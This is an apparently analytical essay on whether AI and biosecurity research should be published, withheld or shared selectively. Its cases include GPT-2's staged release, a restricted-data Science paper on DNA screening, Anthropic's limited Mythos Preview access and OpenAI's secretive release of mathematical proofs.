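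If every developer has the same algorithms, only computing power and data still separate them, so more developers will be close to the front. Bostrom then supposed that some of the work needed to control an AI system can't start until the system is otherwise complete, and takes six months. A developer two years ahead of its rivals can do that work and still be first, but one that is three months ahead has to choose between finishing the work and keeping its lead. The same problem arises if the safe version of a system runs a hundred times slower than the unsafe one. Having more competitors near the front also makes it more likely that at least one will go ahead without adequate safeguards, much as a dangerous finding is more likely to get out when more groups hold it.

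Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, estimated that the United States could pause alone for around six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that favours an international halt. Bostrom's six months of safety work would use up that entire lead. The leading companies had already stopped publishing many of their methods by 2025, so secrecy had not given them the long lead that Bostrom's argument depends on. The lead might have been shorter still if they had published everything, but nobody can measure by how much.

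Bostrom saw benefits in openness too. It makes a small group less likely to keep the gains from advanced AI for itself, and developers who expect to share the gains even if they lose the race have less reason to hurry. He also argued that outsiders help more with safety than with performance, because developers get constant objective feedback on how well a system performs but can easily fool themselves about whether it is safe. Even so, he judged that the tighter race did important harm to the chances of keeping advanced AI under control.

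Bostrom's conclusion varied with what developers share. He considered openness about safety techniques "unambiguously good", provided that it did not reveal too much else, and he welcomed openness about a project's goals and governance. News of what AI systems can do helps society prepare but may also speed up the race. Publishing algorithms and code is most dangerous late in development. Early publications will have spread everywhere by then, so a developer could publish at first and stop later. But if a developer can stop at the critical moment, its rivals have no reason to trust that it will share the gains. He called his analysis preliminary, and it rests on reasoning about a future race, with no historical data.

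### Who has withheld research, and why

*2018 update our new research directions* (2018) set out MIRI's new policy of secrecy by default. Most results would stay inside the institute unless it decided to release them, usually because it expected a specific gain in safety. Nate Soares, MIRI's executive director, explained that the institute could not tell in advance which ideas about controlling AI would also help people build stronger AI. He thought ideas like interval arithmetic were safe to publish, because it carries an upper and a lower bound through a calculation, which makes the answer more trustworthy but no faster to compute. But probability theory was central to the discovery of machine learning, and he thought the uses of an insight of that sort would be hard to predict. Working out an idea's consequences can take years, so he wanted long delays before release.

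Soares's other reasons had little to do with attackers. Researchers had been avoiding promising ideas because they might be dangerous to share, and they reported thinking more freely at retreats where everyone had agreed not to share anything discussed. He also thought that MIRI's early results were too confused to be much use to others. He expected the policy to make it harder to recruit, raise money, get useful criticism and work with outsiders, and expected MIRI to bear most of these difficulties in full.

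According to Axios' *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* (2018), MIRI was the first prominent AI research organisation to stop publishing all of its findings openly. Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, told Axios that this was useful because it would show others what happens. MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020) reported that the secret work Soares had been most excited about had "largely failed". He did not know whether to blame the execution, the difficulty of the subject or the underlying theory. Critics outside MIRI might have found a flaw in the theory sooner, but open research programmes often fail too. Outsiders cannot tell whether the policy stopped anything dangerous from spreading.

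Companies have mixed motives for withholding research. OpenAI's charter, which Axios quoted in 2018, predicted that "safety and security concerns will reduce our traditional publishing in the future". When OpenAI later kept GPT-4's design secret, it cited competition. Bostrom noted that companies also have a reason to publish, because talented researchers want to build a reputation and prefer employers who let them present their work. Withholding a training method for profit keeps it out of dangerous hands just as withholding it from caution would. But the profit motive gives a company no reason to hold back a dangerous method that it can profitably sell.

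Withholding a method also leaves its discoverer free to use it. Scher and colleagues would therefore have states forbid some AI research under a treaty, led by the United States and China, that also caps the computing power used for training. They admit that restricting research is "normally a bad idea", but argue that better algorithms undo limits on computing power. If the computation needed for a given capability keeps falling to a third each year, as in the estimate they cite, training that needs 16 top-end chips today would need less than one in three years, and governments would have to monitor ordinary computers. A single discovery can also cause a large, unexpected drop. The transformer alone cut the computation needed by a factor of about seven, equivalent to roughly two years' progress.

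Such a ban would be hard to enforce. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, reports that researchers developed about half of the algorithmic innovations in two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, with the equivalent of fewer than eight top-end chips. He knows of no method that could reliably find every group working at that scale. However, many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, and the large experiments needed to test them are easier to detect. He lists 28 verification methods, including interviews with researchers, rewards for whistleblowers and review of papers before publication. He guesses that a ban would cut effort on such research to between 1 and 10 percent of its earlier level, but calls the figure speculative.

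### Objections and replies

Outsiders can rarely check a claim that something is too dangerous to publish. In February 2019 OpenAI withheld the full version of GPT-2, a text generator, because it feared the model would make disinformation and spam cheaper to produce. It released progressively larger versions, ending with the full model in November, and reported minimal evidence of misuse. A critic can conclude that the danger was imaginary. Hagendorff, however, doubted the monitoring, which mainly covered online communities and could not detect hidden or future misuse. The evidence fits both views, so even full release did not settle whether the fear was justified.

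Hagendorff proposes making such claims more specific. A reviewer would ask how many people a misuse could hurt and how soon, how hard the knowledge is to obtain, how much skill it takes to use, and whether anyone would notice the misuse. Critics could then dispute specific points, but the questions don't provide probabilities, and the person best placed to answer them usually works for the laboratory that made the finding.

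One objection to withholding knowledge is that secrecy protects mistakes and private interests. Bostrom granted much of this in 2011, writing that restrictions on information have often served special interests and citing Arthur Kantrowitz's argument that people with access to secrets gain status and power from keeping them. Krakovna's *Clopen AI* (2016) described a justified fear of concentrating the power to create human-level AI. But people who publish have interests too, and Hagendorff expects some scientists to play down the risks of their own work to get it through a review. If neither the owner of a secret nor the author of a paper is a neutral judge, someone else should help decide what to publish.

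One argument Bostrom found for complete openness is that norms of truthfulness are fragile and may collapse if scientists allow themselves convenient exceptions. He also thought that in many cases the best response to an information hazard is to ignore it, because ignorance is often more dangerous than knowledge.

Hagendorff disputes the claim that withholding is pointless because someone else will make the discovery anyway. He replies that someone else only might, and that restraint spreads by example. The unilateralist's curse supports his reply, because if ten groups each expect another to publish, each has a reason to publish first.

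Finally, many attackers may never read a research paper, because most people who misuse AI want a working tool. Hagendorff found that such tools were already easy to get in 2019. While OpenAI was withholding GPT-2, other organisations ran free websites where anyone could generate fake news or other text. Withholding papers does little against people who can use these tools, or against the most capable attackers if they can work out the method themselves. It matters most for people who could follow a published method but could not have invented it. That group may grow. Scher expects AI systems to do a substantial share of AI research in future, and a system able to do that could also carry out a published method for someone who does not understand it.

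## The case for sharing selectively

Someone who could follow a dangerous method but not invent it needs the details to use it. A laboratory can therefore announce a finding but withhold the details, or share them only with people building a defence. Many researchers prefer these options to full publication or complete secrecy, and some companies now use them routinely.

Whittlestone and Ovadya (2019), in *The tension between openness and prudence in responsible AI research*, divided decisions about release into content (what to release), timing (when) and distribution (to whom). For example, a group that builds a program to imitate people's voices could publish the paper without the trained model, wait until banks have stopped identifying customers by voice, or give the model only to researchers who build detectors. Whittlestone and Ovadya noted that AI researchers already made such choices,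 usually for practical or commercial reasons. Few published everything another group would need to repeat the work.

They also thought most disputes about openness stemmed from different beliefs about facts. People disagree about how likely misuse is and how much power secrecy gives to a few rich laboratories. Some doubt that withholding works, while others think even a short delay gives people time to build defences. People who expect much more dangerous systems soon also want the field to practise restraint before it becomes necessary.

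Shevlane (2022), in *Structured Access*, applied the idea to AI systems themselves. Under structured access, the developer limits what people can do with the system and stops them from altering or reverse-engineering it. Shevlane thought this worked best when the system runs on the developer's computers and people reach it over the internet. Under managed access, the holder gives sensitive material only to vetted people who accept conditions. Many schemes combine structured and managed access.

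In *Differential Technology Development* (2022), Jonas Sandbrink and co-authors proposed that governments, funders and researchers influence the order in which technologies arrive, by delaying those that increase risk and speeding up those that reduce it. Risk-reducing technologies include those that make a dangerous technology safer, defend against it or replace it. Applied to sharing, this principle means that a repair for a security flaw should reach users before a description of the flaw does. The principle is harder to apply when the same knowledge produces both the danger and the defence.

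### GPT-2 and staged release

In February 2018, Miles Brundage, Shahar Avin and 24 co-authors published *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*. They asked AI researchers to consider assessing the risks of work in the most worrying areas before publishing it, licensing access through a central provider, and sharing some results only among trusted organisations.

OpenAI, some of whose staff had worked on that report, tried a form of this a year later with GPT-2. It released a version with 124 million parameters, or weights, in February 2019, followed by versions with 355 million in May, 774 million in August and 1.5 billion in November. It gave a few outside research groups early access to the larger versions under legal agreements.

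Those groups supplied much of the evidence for the final decision. Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain at Cornell University asked people how credible they found the text that each version wrote. The 355-million version scored 6.07 out of 10, the 774-million version 6.72 and the full model 6.91. OpenAI said the small gain between the last two made it more inclined to release the full model. This is an argument from marginal risk, the extra risk that a disclosure adds beyond what people could already do. OpenAI also concluded that laboratories could coordinate their releases, though with difficulty. Its own detector caught about 95 percent of GPT-2's text, and it concluded that such software was not reliable enough to use alone.

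Many prominent researchers had attacked the original decision. Whittlestone and Ovadya cite Zachary Lipton, who suggested that withholding the model was either futile or a way to create hype. In August 2019 Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, two researchers from Brown University, gave some support to the charge of futility. They trained and released their own model of the same size with about $50,000 worth of cloud computing, more than two months before OpenAI released its full version. The delay therefore kept a model of that size from the public for about six months. The delay was more useful as a way to learn, because outsiders could study each version before the next one came out. Staged release only works this way when danger grows gradually with size and misuse is visible. In 2020 OpenAI kept the weights of GPT-3 and offered access over the internet, which is structured access in Shevlane's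 sense.

### The *Science* paper with restricted data

Companies that make custom DNA screen orders to stop customers from obtaining the genes for toxins. Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues (2025) reported in *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* that freely available AI design software could produce altered versions of dangerous proteins that the screening tools did not reliably detect.

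Bruce Wittmann and Eric Horvitz of Microsoft had found the problem in 2023 while preparing for a workshop. Wittmann said in a Microsoft Research podcast that the main screening tools had a first fix within about two weeks. The team then worked confidentially with DNA companies, governments and biosecurity organisations to test the fixes on 72 proteins. Around July 2024 it told the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group that now has more than 40 members, about the weakness and the improved software. The first public version of the paper, which left out many details, appeared in December 2024.

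Deciding what to publish took between a year and a half and nearly two years by Wittmann's estimate, far longer than finding or repairing the flaw. Some of the experts the team consulted wanted full disclosure so that other people could build defences, while others wanted to share nothing. According to *Preventing the next bioweapon* (2025), an article in MIT's student newspaper, The Tech, *Science* rejected the first submission because the description was too vague for anyone to reproduce the study. The peer reviewers wanted some of the details the team had held back.

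Tessa Alexanian, a co-author who works for the non-profit International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), explained in the podcast that the team settled the question by asking, for each item, what someone might do with it and whether publishing it would change the risk. Because the design software was already free, this test let them publish much more than they had in 2024. Anyone can read in the article about the weakness, how the team tested the screening tools, and the repairs, which greatly improved detection.

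The team restricted three kinds of material, in separate tiers: the altered protein sequences, the same sequences with a record of which ones the screening tools had caught, and the code. Each could save a malicious person some work, and Alexanian thought the record of results would save more than the sequences alone.

IBBIS holds this material and decides who may have it. According to Horvitz in Microsoft Research's *When AI Meets Biology*, applicants state their identity, affiliation and intended use, and a committee of biosecurity experts reviews each request. Successful applicants sign an agreement that includes non-disclosure terms. IBBIS may declassify material once the risk falls, and may hand the scheme to another trusted organisation if it has to close. Microsoft gave IBBIS an endowment to run the scheme indefinitely, modelled on a hundred-year study of AI at Stanford University.

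Alexanian said that the committee expects to admit applicants unless it finds reasons to refuse them. An applicant without a recognised institution can explain why, and anyone it refuses receives a list of reasons and can dispute them. Horvitz believed that no leading journal had formally accepted such an arrangement before.

The long delay had a drawback, even though the repairs came first. James Diggans of Twist Bioscience, a DNA company that took part, pointed out that the AI tools in the study were two years old by the time it appeared. He wanted the work repeated every six months. That will be possible only if later teams can reuse the IBBIS scheme without another two years of deliberation. By late 2025, IBBIS was already discussing similar arrangements with other researchers.

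### Restricting a whole model

In April 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, applied managed access to an entire AI system, Claude Mythos Preview. It judged that the model could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had already found thousands of severe flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, had gone unnoticed for 27 years.

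Anthropic gave the model to eleven partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software. They were to use it to find and repair flaws in their own systems before attackers had a similarly capable tool. The company offered up to $100 million in free use and did not plan to release this model generally. It described individual flaws only after maintainers had repaired them. For many others it published a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from a document. The code does not reveal the document's contents, but the company can later show that the document matches it, which proves that the company had the document when it published the code.

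The first partners found more than 10,000 severe flaws within weeks. In June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more participants from over 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. The company expected many competitors to have similarly strong models within six to twelve months, some perhaps without safeguards. By October, Anthropic had widened the scheme again. Its *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes three tiers of access to the company's strongest models for vetted security professionals, while the versions open to everyone block most cybersecurity work.

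This is differential technology development in practice, and its value depends on how fast people can repair software. Anthropic wrote that the bottleneck had moved from finding flaws to verifying, reporting and repairing the large number found, so not all of the ten thousand flaws discovered have been repaired. The company also thought that hundreds of thousands of organisations and individuals would eventually need such tools, and about 200 organisations had them in June. But many participants maintain software that others use, so one repair can protect many users who never see the model. Anthropic estimated that a major attack on most of the new partners could affect more than 100 million people.

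### Grading biological data and tools

The DNA team and Anthropic restricted material after discovering that it was dangerous. Several proposals from 2026 would instead have scientists sort biological data and software by risk in advance.

*Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) proposes five levels of control for newly created data. The lowest covers the vast majority of biological data and carries no restrictions. The other four cover data that could teach an AI system more about what makes viruses dangerous. At the second level, users would apply for access and work under monitoring. The levels above that would require an accredited identity, then approval for each use, then screening in advance.

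For the top levels, Bloomfield and colleagues want researchers to use secure computing facilities known as trusted research environments. A researcher sends a program to the data, and only results that staff or software have checked can leave. Health researchers in England already study patient records this way through a service called OpenSAFELY.

Some evidence suggests that controlling data would matter. Developers left certain virus data out of the training of two biological AI models, ESM3 and Evo 2, and both then did worse on tasks involving viruses. Evo 2 improved after further training on such data. This may be why Bloomfield and colleagues want to control data before they reach developers. If the data are public, anyone with the skill can put back what a careful developer left out.

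They admit that the levels assume a model needs data closely related to a dangerous ability to acquire it. But some models already use less specialised data to predict how well viruses spread. If AI systems can learn dangerous abilities from data in the unrestricted level, the framework would need revision. The scheme also does nothing about data already in public databases. During a serious outbreak, they would lift the restrictions on data about the pathogen responsible, because sharing it quickly could save many lives.

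Others would set access according to each tool's risk. *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter and Butchello, 2026), written for the non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative, recommends full open release only for tools in the lowest of four risk levels, because users of a fully open tool can remove its safeguards. For riskier tools it suggests access over the internet, with lighter checks on users than a full download would need, because the provider can monitor use. Google DeepMind does something similar with its protein program AlphaFold 3. Anyone can use a version online, but only people with an academic or other non-commercial affiliation can download the weights.

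Feldman, Feldman and Anton (2026) argue in *Know Your Scientist* for checking who uses biological AI tools, because filters on the tools' output will miss some threats. An AI company can often recognise a dangerous request for computer code, but nobody can reliably predict what a new protein will do. The paper proposes three tiers of vetting, based on the checks that banks make on customers to prevent money laundering.

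### Who decides, and who gets in

Selective sharing gives someone the power to refuse access. Whittlestone and Ovadya warned that laboratories could use the danger of misuse as an excuse to keep advances to themselves, and Anthropic's position shows why the worry is reasonable. It built Mythos Preview, chose who could use it and set the price they would pay once the free use ran out. BetaKit's *Canadian government gains access to Anthropic’s powerful Mythos model* notes that the June expansion came a day after Anthropic filed confidentially to sell shares to the public, and that some critics called the restriction a marketing ploy. The 10,000 flaws suggest that the danger was real, but outsiders cannot tell how much commercial advantage also influenced the decision to restrict access. Anthropic has said that an independent body might eventually take over this kind of work.

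IBBIS is closer to what the critics want because it does not sell the material, although Microsoft's endowment pays for the scheme. Bloomfield and colleagues would go further and create a public board for biological data whose members are neither hostile to scientists nor their funders. They also want deadlines and a right of appeal, because committees at the US National Institutes of Health can take months to decide who may see human genetic data, and scientists have complained that some decisions look arbitrary and are hard or impossible to appeal. However, an outside board can only share what somebody hands over, and a company that wants to keep a dangerous method for itself will not apply unless the law requires it.

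Any test of legitimacy also tends to favour people at well-known institutions. *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* (2024) raised this problem for university researchers, who increasingly depend on companies for access to large models, and recommended standard rules for granting it. If an application requires an institutional email address, a professor in Boston can easily supply one, but an independent researcher in a poor country may not be able to. Money can also limit access. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026), the company's guide for applicants, excludes people on its free plan. Bloomfield and colleagues expect that secure facilities with enough computing power for AI will be expensive, and ask the US Congress to pay for one that small laboratories could use.

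Countries face a similar problem. Free Press Journal's *Few Indian Entities Get Access To Anthropic's Mythos AI Model* reported in June 2026 that a small number of Indian organisations had gained access, without naming them. Canada's government got access through its cybersecurity agency, but BetaKit observed that this access still depended on the will of an American company. It also depended on the American government, which in June issued an export control directive to suspend all access to two newer models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. By October, Anthropic was again offering its strongest models to vetted customers.

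Carter and Butchello think offering tools over the internet can ease the conflict between security and fairness, since people without powerful computers can use a hosted tool more easily than a downloaded one. This argument is good for ordinary users but weaker for scientists who need to take a model apart, or for unexpected newcomers like those who took up DuPont's mice. IBBIS's practice of looking for reasons to refuse suits newcomers better, provided they hear of the scheme and apply.

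Restricted access also makes results harder to check. The dispute over the DNA paper showed that a journal may refuse work that nobody can reproduce. The IBBIS scheme answers that objection by letting qualified critics obtain the data and code and repeat the analysis, but a critic who has signed a non-disclosure agreement may have to describe an error without showing the data that reveal it. Outsiders have less evidence about Mythos Preview. Anthropic and partners who had received free use of the model reported the early findings themselves. The hashes will show when the company knew of a flaw, but readers can't judge how serious it was until the details appear. Jon Ferguson of the Canadian Internet Registration Authority told BetaKit that the model might be more clever marketing than a technological revolution, which he could have tested with wider access.

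Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that a few members of a private online forum had gained access to Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic announced its restricted release. Arab News' *Anthropic’s Mythos model accessed by unauthorized users, Bloomberg News reports* (2026) reported that they kept using it regularly, though not for cybersecurity. Anthropic said it was investigating a report of access through a supplier's systems, a route that would not require breaking into Anthropic's own computers.

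The risk of a leak grows with the number of participants, as in the unilateralist's curse. If each of 200 organisations independently had a 1 percent chance of letting an outsider in, the chance of at least one leak would be 87 percent. Kevin Kirkwood, the security chief of the software company Exabeam, warned in SC Media's *Anthropic grants Mythos access to 150 more organizations, plans wider release* that more partners bring more problems of access control and more damage if the controls fail. A scheme that admits more participants in fairness to poorer institutions therefore has to spend more on security.

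The harm from a leak depends on what the outsider gets. Someone who steals an account can use a hosted model only until the developer notices and closes the account, and never gets the weights, whereas someone who copies a file of restricted sequences keeps it for good. Bloomfield and colleagues suggest hiding a different mark in each user's copy of sensitive data, which would show whose copy had leaked, but they say these marks do not yet reliably survive editing.

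## The claims of companies, states and countries without leading laboratories

Much of the secrecy around AI would exist even if the knowledge were harmless. Companies keep training methods secret to recover what they spent on finding them, and governments guard such methods to stay ahead of other governments. Countries without a leading developer (one of the few companies that train the most capable models) ask for more sharing because AI's failures will affect them anyway and they need the knowledge for their own development.

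Because knowledge is non-rival, a company still knows its training method after a second company learns it, but it loses its advantage over that company. Stiglitz's point that one more user costs nothing is therefore true for the world as a whole, but not for the company that was ahead.

### Secrecy as a return on investment

Suppose a company spends $100 million on experiments and finds one training method that works. If its rivals can read about the method, they pay only for the chips to run it, so they can sell an equally good model for less. A patent would protect the company poorly, since outsiders can rarely see how a rival trained its model. Secrecy protects the method without requiring the company to detect copying, and it costs taxpayers nothing.

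It also pays for research that governments have not funded on the same scale. Albergotti (2024), in *Tech companies go dark about AI advances. That's a problem for innovation*, noted that the Apollo programme took 4.4 percent of the US federal budget in 1966, and that public spending on AI research was a far smaller share. Private investors can expect a large return. Anthropic's revenue rose from $1 billion in late 2024 to $30 billion in 2026, according to A News.

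For about a decade, technology companies recruited academics by promising that they could keep publishing. Google published its transformer paper during that period. After ChatGPT's success, the leading companies began asking staff to keep their results secret and sometimes to stop publishing altogether. When Albergotti asked the head of one major AI company whether it would publish its discoveries, the executive looked at him as if he were crazy. Meta was then the exception among the large companies. Anthropic said it would publish all its safety research but withhold findings about capabilities for competitive reasons. Bostrom's analysis of openness favours much the same division on safety grounds, so a company could adopt this policy for either reason.

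A company judges an idea by its own products, so an idea it keeps secret may go unused even if others could develop it. IBM conceived a simplified kind of computer processor, known as RISC, in 1975 and set it aside because it had no business use for it. Researchers at Berkeley heard of the idea five years later and developed it with government money, and practically every smartphone now contains such a processor. Had IBM kept the idea secret, the Berkeley researchers might not have taken it up. Companies that do publish can also take a long time to do so. Google DeepMind announced in 2024 that its AlphaProof system had solved three hard competition problems, but its methods took more than a year to appear in a journal, as Scientific American reported.

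The Foundation Model Transparency Index, produced by researchers at Stanford and other universities, scores companies out of 100 on what they disclose about their data, computing power, models and the effects of their models. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) reported an average of 40, down from 58 a year earlier and close to the 37 of the first edition in 2023. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. Part of the fall may be due to the new questions and companies added to the index in 2025. A News reported that Stanford's separate AI Index for 2026, a yearly survey of the field, found that the most advanced models were the least transparent, and that companies disclosed little about how they train them.

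IBM's score shows that a company can disclose a lot and still sell its models, but IBM is not competing to build the most capable ones. The investment argument is also stronger for some of the missing information than for the rest. A rival could copy a training recipe, but would gain much less from figures on how people use a model or how often it harms them. Wan and colleagues found companies especially secretive about usage and harm too.

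### OpenAI's mathematical results

In 2026 the dispute over company secrecy reached mathematics, where researchers expect a claim to come with a proof. On 8 September OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow that carries a $1 million prize. According to Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out*, the company said it had spent millions of dollars on computing for such problems after hearing that Anthropic had already solved one. Its unreleased model kept producing proofs, and OpenAI said it had many more results but gave no details.

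OpenAI had also approached some leading mathematicians about setting up an advisory board. They instead formed an independent, unpaid group called AGMAI (the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence). It asked mathematicians how companies should release such work and received more than 600 replies. AGMAI's *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026) says that companies should ideally not test advanced problems on models that other scientists cannot use, but that if they do get significant results, they should release them responsibly.

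A week later OpenAI posted 722 papers on 372 problems. The papers were public, but many people could not read them. Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) quotes a mathematician who looked up the solution to one of his favourite problems and said that, as a journal editor, he would have thrown the paper away.

Engadget's *OpenAI announces new discoveries in mathematics, computer science and physics* describes three methods of release that OpenAI tried on 26 October. OpenAI published a result about waves directly. It also published a disproof of the exponential time hypothesis, a widely used assumption about the minimum time computers need to solve certain problems, and asked outside experts to explain it. It gave its physics result only to five physicists, who would decide when to release it.

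The physics result was a proof that Yang–Mills theory, which describes three of the four fundamental forces, has a sound mathematical basis. OpenAI's model produced the proof on 9 September. The company said it waited because the work was long and complex. It said a version in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step, was finished on 16 October. The physicists published the Lean version on 10 November but held back the 1,147 pages of explanation until late that month. About eleven weeks passed between the discovery and full publication.

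Mathematicians at a Royal Society meeting on 29 October said that secrecy makes needless errors more likely and can create an illusion of progress, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. The Navier–Stokes proof gives their worry some support. Within a month of its publication, a team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge found that the Lean code and the written paper contained different arguments. Hansen thought the code probably did solve the problem, so the error was in the explanation, but only people with both documents could have found it.

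On his blog, Peter Woit, a mathematician at Columbia University, attacked the handling of the physics result. In *Secret Unified Physics Slop* (2026) he complained that readers could not tell exactly what OpenAI claimed to have proved. When the Lean code appeared, he argued in *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt* that the official statement of the prize problem excludes this kind of existence proof. The five physicists had judged that the proof solves the first half of the problem, and Edward Witten, who helped write the official statement, called it a "very important milestone" in Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*. Outsiders could not properly debate which reading was right while the proof was secret.

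The physicists defended the delay, saying they had neither expected nor asked for the result and thought it their responsibility to check it before distributing it. They compared this to the checks moderators make before posting papers on a public server. A reader of Woit's later post, *The Shepherds Release the Flock*, replied that such moderators do not post a paper's title and summary while withholding the paper.

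The defence is good for the weeks before 26 October. OpenAI had just drawn criticism for unreadable papers, several of which needed correction or withdrawal, so waiting for a computer check was sensible. The defence is much weaker after that date, because OpenAI had announced a result that nobody else could test. Keeping the explanation secret after 10 November achieved even less, because other groups were using AI agents to write their own within hours of the code's release.

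The investment argument does not help OpenAI here either. The company sells access to models, not theorems, and said it would seek no academic credit for the results. But it had a lot to gain from publicity, because it was preparing to go public at a reported valuation of up to $1.4 trillion.

Publishing the proofs would also leave part of the complaint unanswered. Russell Impagliazzo, one of the scientists who proposed the exponential time hypothesis, told AFP that a human who solves a problem shares the thinking as well as the solution, and that the thinking is often more valuable. In the same interview, published in The Standard as *Shock, vindication, regret*, he said that access to the model is the closest substitute. Such access is also what OpenAI has the strongest commercial reason to restrict.

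### A lead as a security asset

A government can make a stronger argument for secrecy than a company can, because it is responsible for its citizens' safety. Anthropic's Mythos Preview found thousands of unknown flaws in widely used software. If a hostile government had had such a model first, it could have used the flaws to break into those systems, while a friendly one could have fixed them. A government that let its companies publish the methods behind such a model would help every rival and have nothing left to offer in return for restraint. This argument applies even to methods that only a rival state, and no criminal, could afford to use.

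On 16 October 2026 China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some for models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reported that a Chinese company would need permission to deploy a restricted model abroad, but not to let foreigners use it through a website, an app or a programming interface. The draft exempts technology already public through papers or open-source releases, and would simplify licensing for new open-source exports. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) added that exporters must register these technologies in advance until the final list takes effect.

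The exemption makes sense because controlling a published method would burden Chinese exporters without keeping it from foreigners, who could read the paper. The draft keeps unpublished methods as club goods. Chinese companies could still earn money from foreign customers without handing over the models.

American politicians have worried about Chinese knowledge entering the country. On 20 November the Republican chairs of two House committees reported that American companies, including Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor, were adopting Chinese open-weight models. According to The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026), the companies liked the models because they were cheap, effective and easy to customise. The chairs called their adoption a security risk and warned that removing the models later would take years.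 They recommended barring the models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and building up American open models.

The chairs worried about dependence on a rival. Dependence can be dangerous even when each user gains, but restricting the models also gives up those gains. How much a country benefits from guarding its methods depends on how long its lead lasts, and in AI, rivals have often caught up within months.

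### Countries without a leading developer

A country with no leading developer has no say in whether a foreign company releases a model that helps people break into hospitals' computers, even though its own hospitals face the attacks. Its officials need to know what the models can do and how they fail, and they often have to rely on what a foreign company tells them. These countries also want AI for medicine, farming and schools, and most cannot afford to repeat research that others have already done. The case for sharing is stronger because the people who gain most from AI and the people who control it live mainly in the few countries that build it.

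Ana Caraiani, a Romanian-born mathematics professor at Imperial College London, said that no institution in Romania could apply to use the models with which OpenAI and Anthropic solve mathematical problems. "Most countries are in that position," she said in Infobae's *Matemáticos temen que OpenAI y Anthropic controlen quién accede a los hallazgos* (2026). Each company had promised $5 million to a fund that gives some researchers access. Martin Hairer, a member of AGMAI, did not think open models could replace the companies' models, because they are not as good. Martin Bridson, president of the Clay Mathematics Institute, contrasted the companies with CERN, the European physics laboratory, where a research board advised by scientific committees decides who may use the main machine.

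Influenza offers a precedent for countries that want a better bargain. For decades, national laboratories sent flu viruses free to a network run by the World Health Organization (WHO), which passed suitable strains to vaccine makers. By the start of 2007, H5N1 bird flu had killed more people in Indonesia than in any other country. Indonesian officials then learned that an Australian company had made a vaccine from an Indonesian strain without asking them. They expected rich countries to buy most of the vaccine in a pandemic. Siti Fadilah Supari, the health minister, stopped sending samples and argued that a country has sovereign rights over the viruses found on its territory.

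The refusal put Indonesians and everyone else at risk, because scientists needed recent samples to see whether the virus was changing and to keep vaccines up to date. In the *Washington Post* in 2008, Richard Holbrooke and Laurie Garrett condemned the idea of sovereignty over viruses as extremely dangerous. But the refusal brought other countries to negotiate. In 2011 the WHO's members adopted the Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework, under which countries share flu viruses that could cause a pandemic and companies that use them give something back. A vaccine maker can, for example, promise to donate at least 10 percent of its output to the WHO during a pandemic. Companies that use the network also pay half of its running costs.

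The WHO's members took four years to reach this bargain for flu, and extending it to more diseases, with more money involved, has proved harder. They tried to do so in the Pandemic Agreement, which they adopted in May 2025. Manufacturers that join its sharing system would offer the WHO a target of 20 percent of their vaccines, treatments and tests during a pandemic emergency, at least half of it free. But countries could not agree how the system would work, so they left the details to an annex and asked negotiators to deliver it by May 2026. No country can sign the agreement until members adopt the annex, and the agreement takes effect only after 60 countries ratify it.

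Countries without AI laboratories have less to bargain with than Indonesia had. Nobody else could supply Indonesia's viruses, whereas a company that loses one country's customers, data or data centre sites can usually find others, so these countries would probably have to act together. When one country uses vaccine doses or computing power, less is left for others, but a test result or a report of a dangerous failure can go to every country without leaving any developer with less. Poorer countries should not have to bargain for that kind of knowledge, although they will have to bargain for chips.

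### Telling safety reasons from other motives

Supari also gave a security reason for withholding the samples, suggesting in a 2008 book that the United States could use them to make biological weapons. American officials denied this. Indonesia's demands for vaccines and a say over the samples fit a complaint about fairness much better than a fear of weapons, which no supply of vaccine would have eased.

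The House chairs described Chinese open-weight models as a security risk, but criminals can misuse an American open model as easily as a Chinese one. The chairs also wanted more American open models, which suggests that they were worried about who made the models rather than about open weights. China's commerce ministry said its export list was partly meant to prevent misuse. The evidence for this is mixed. Allowing hosted access while restricting transfers makes sense for preventing misuse, because the provider can still cut off a user, but it also makes sense for a country that wants foreigners to pay for models without learning how they work.

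Another check is whether the holder guards its most dangerous results most closely. Bridson accepted that some mathematics should stay secret, such as a method for breaking the encryption that protects online commerce. Among OpenAI's October results, the disproof of the exponential time hypothesis came closest to that. Impagliazzo saw no security threat in it, but said later extensions might require stronger encryption. OpenAI published it at once, and its outside reviewers signed no non-disclosure agreement, according to SMARTmania's *Umělá inteligence prý vyvrátila klíčovou hypotézu z roku 1999*. The company withheld the physics proof, which has no obvious harmful use, so that delay was not meant to protect the public from misuse.

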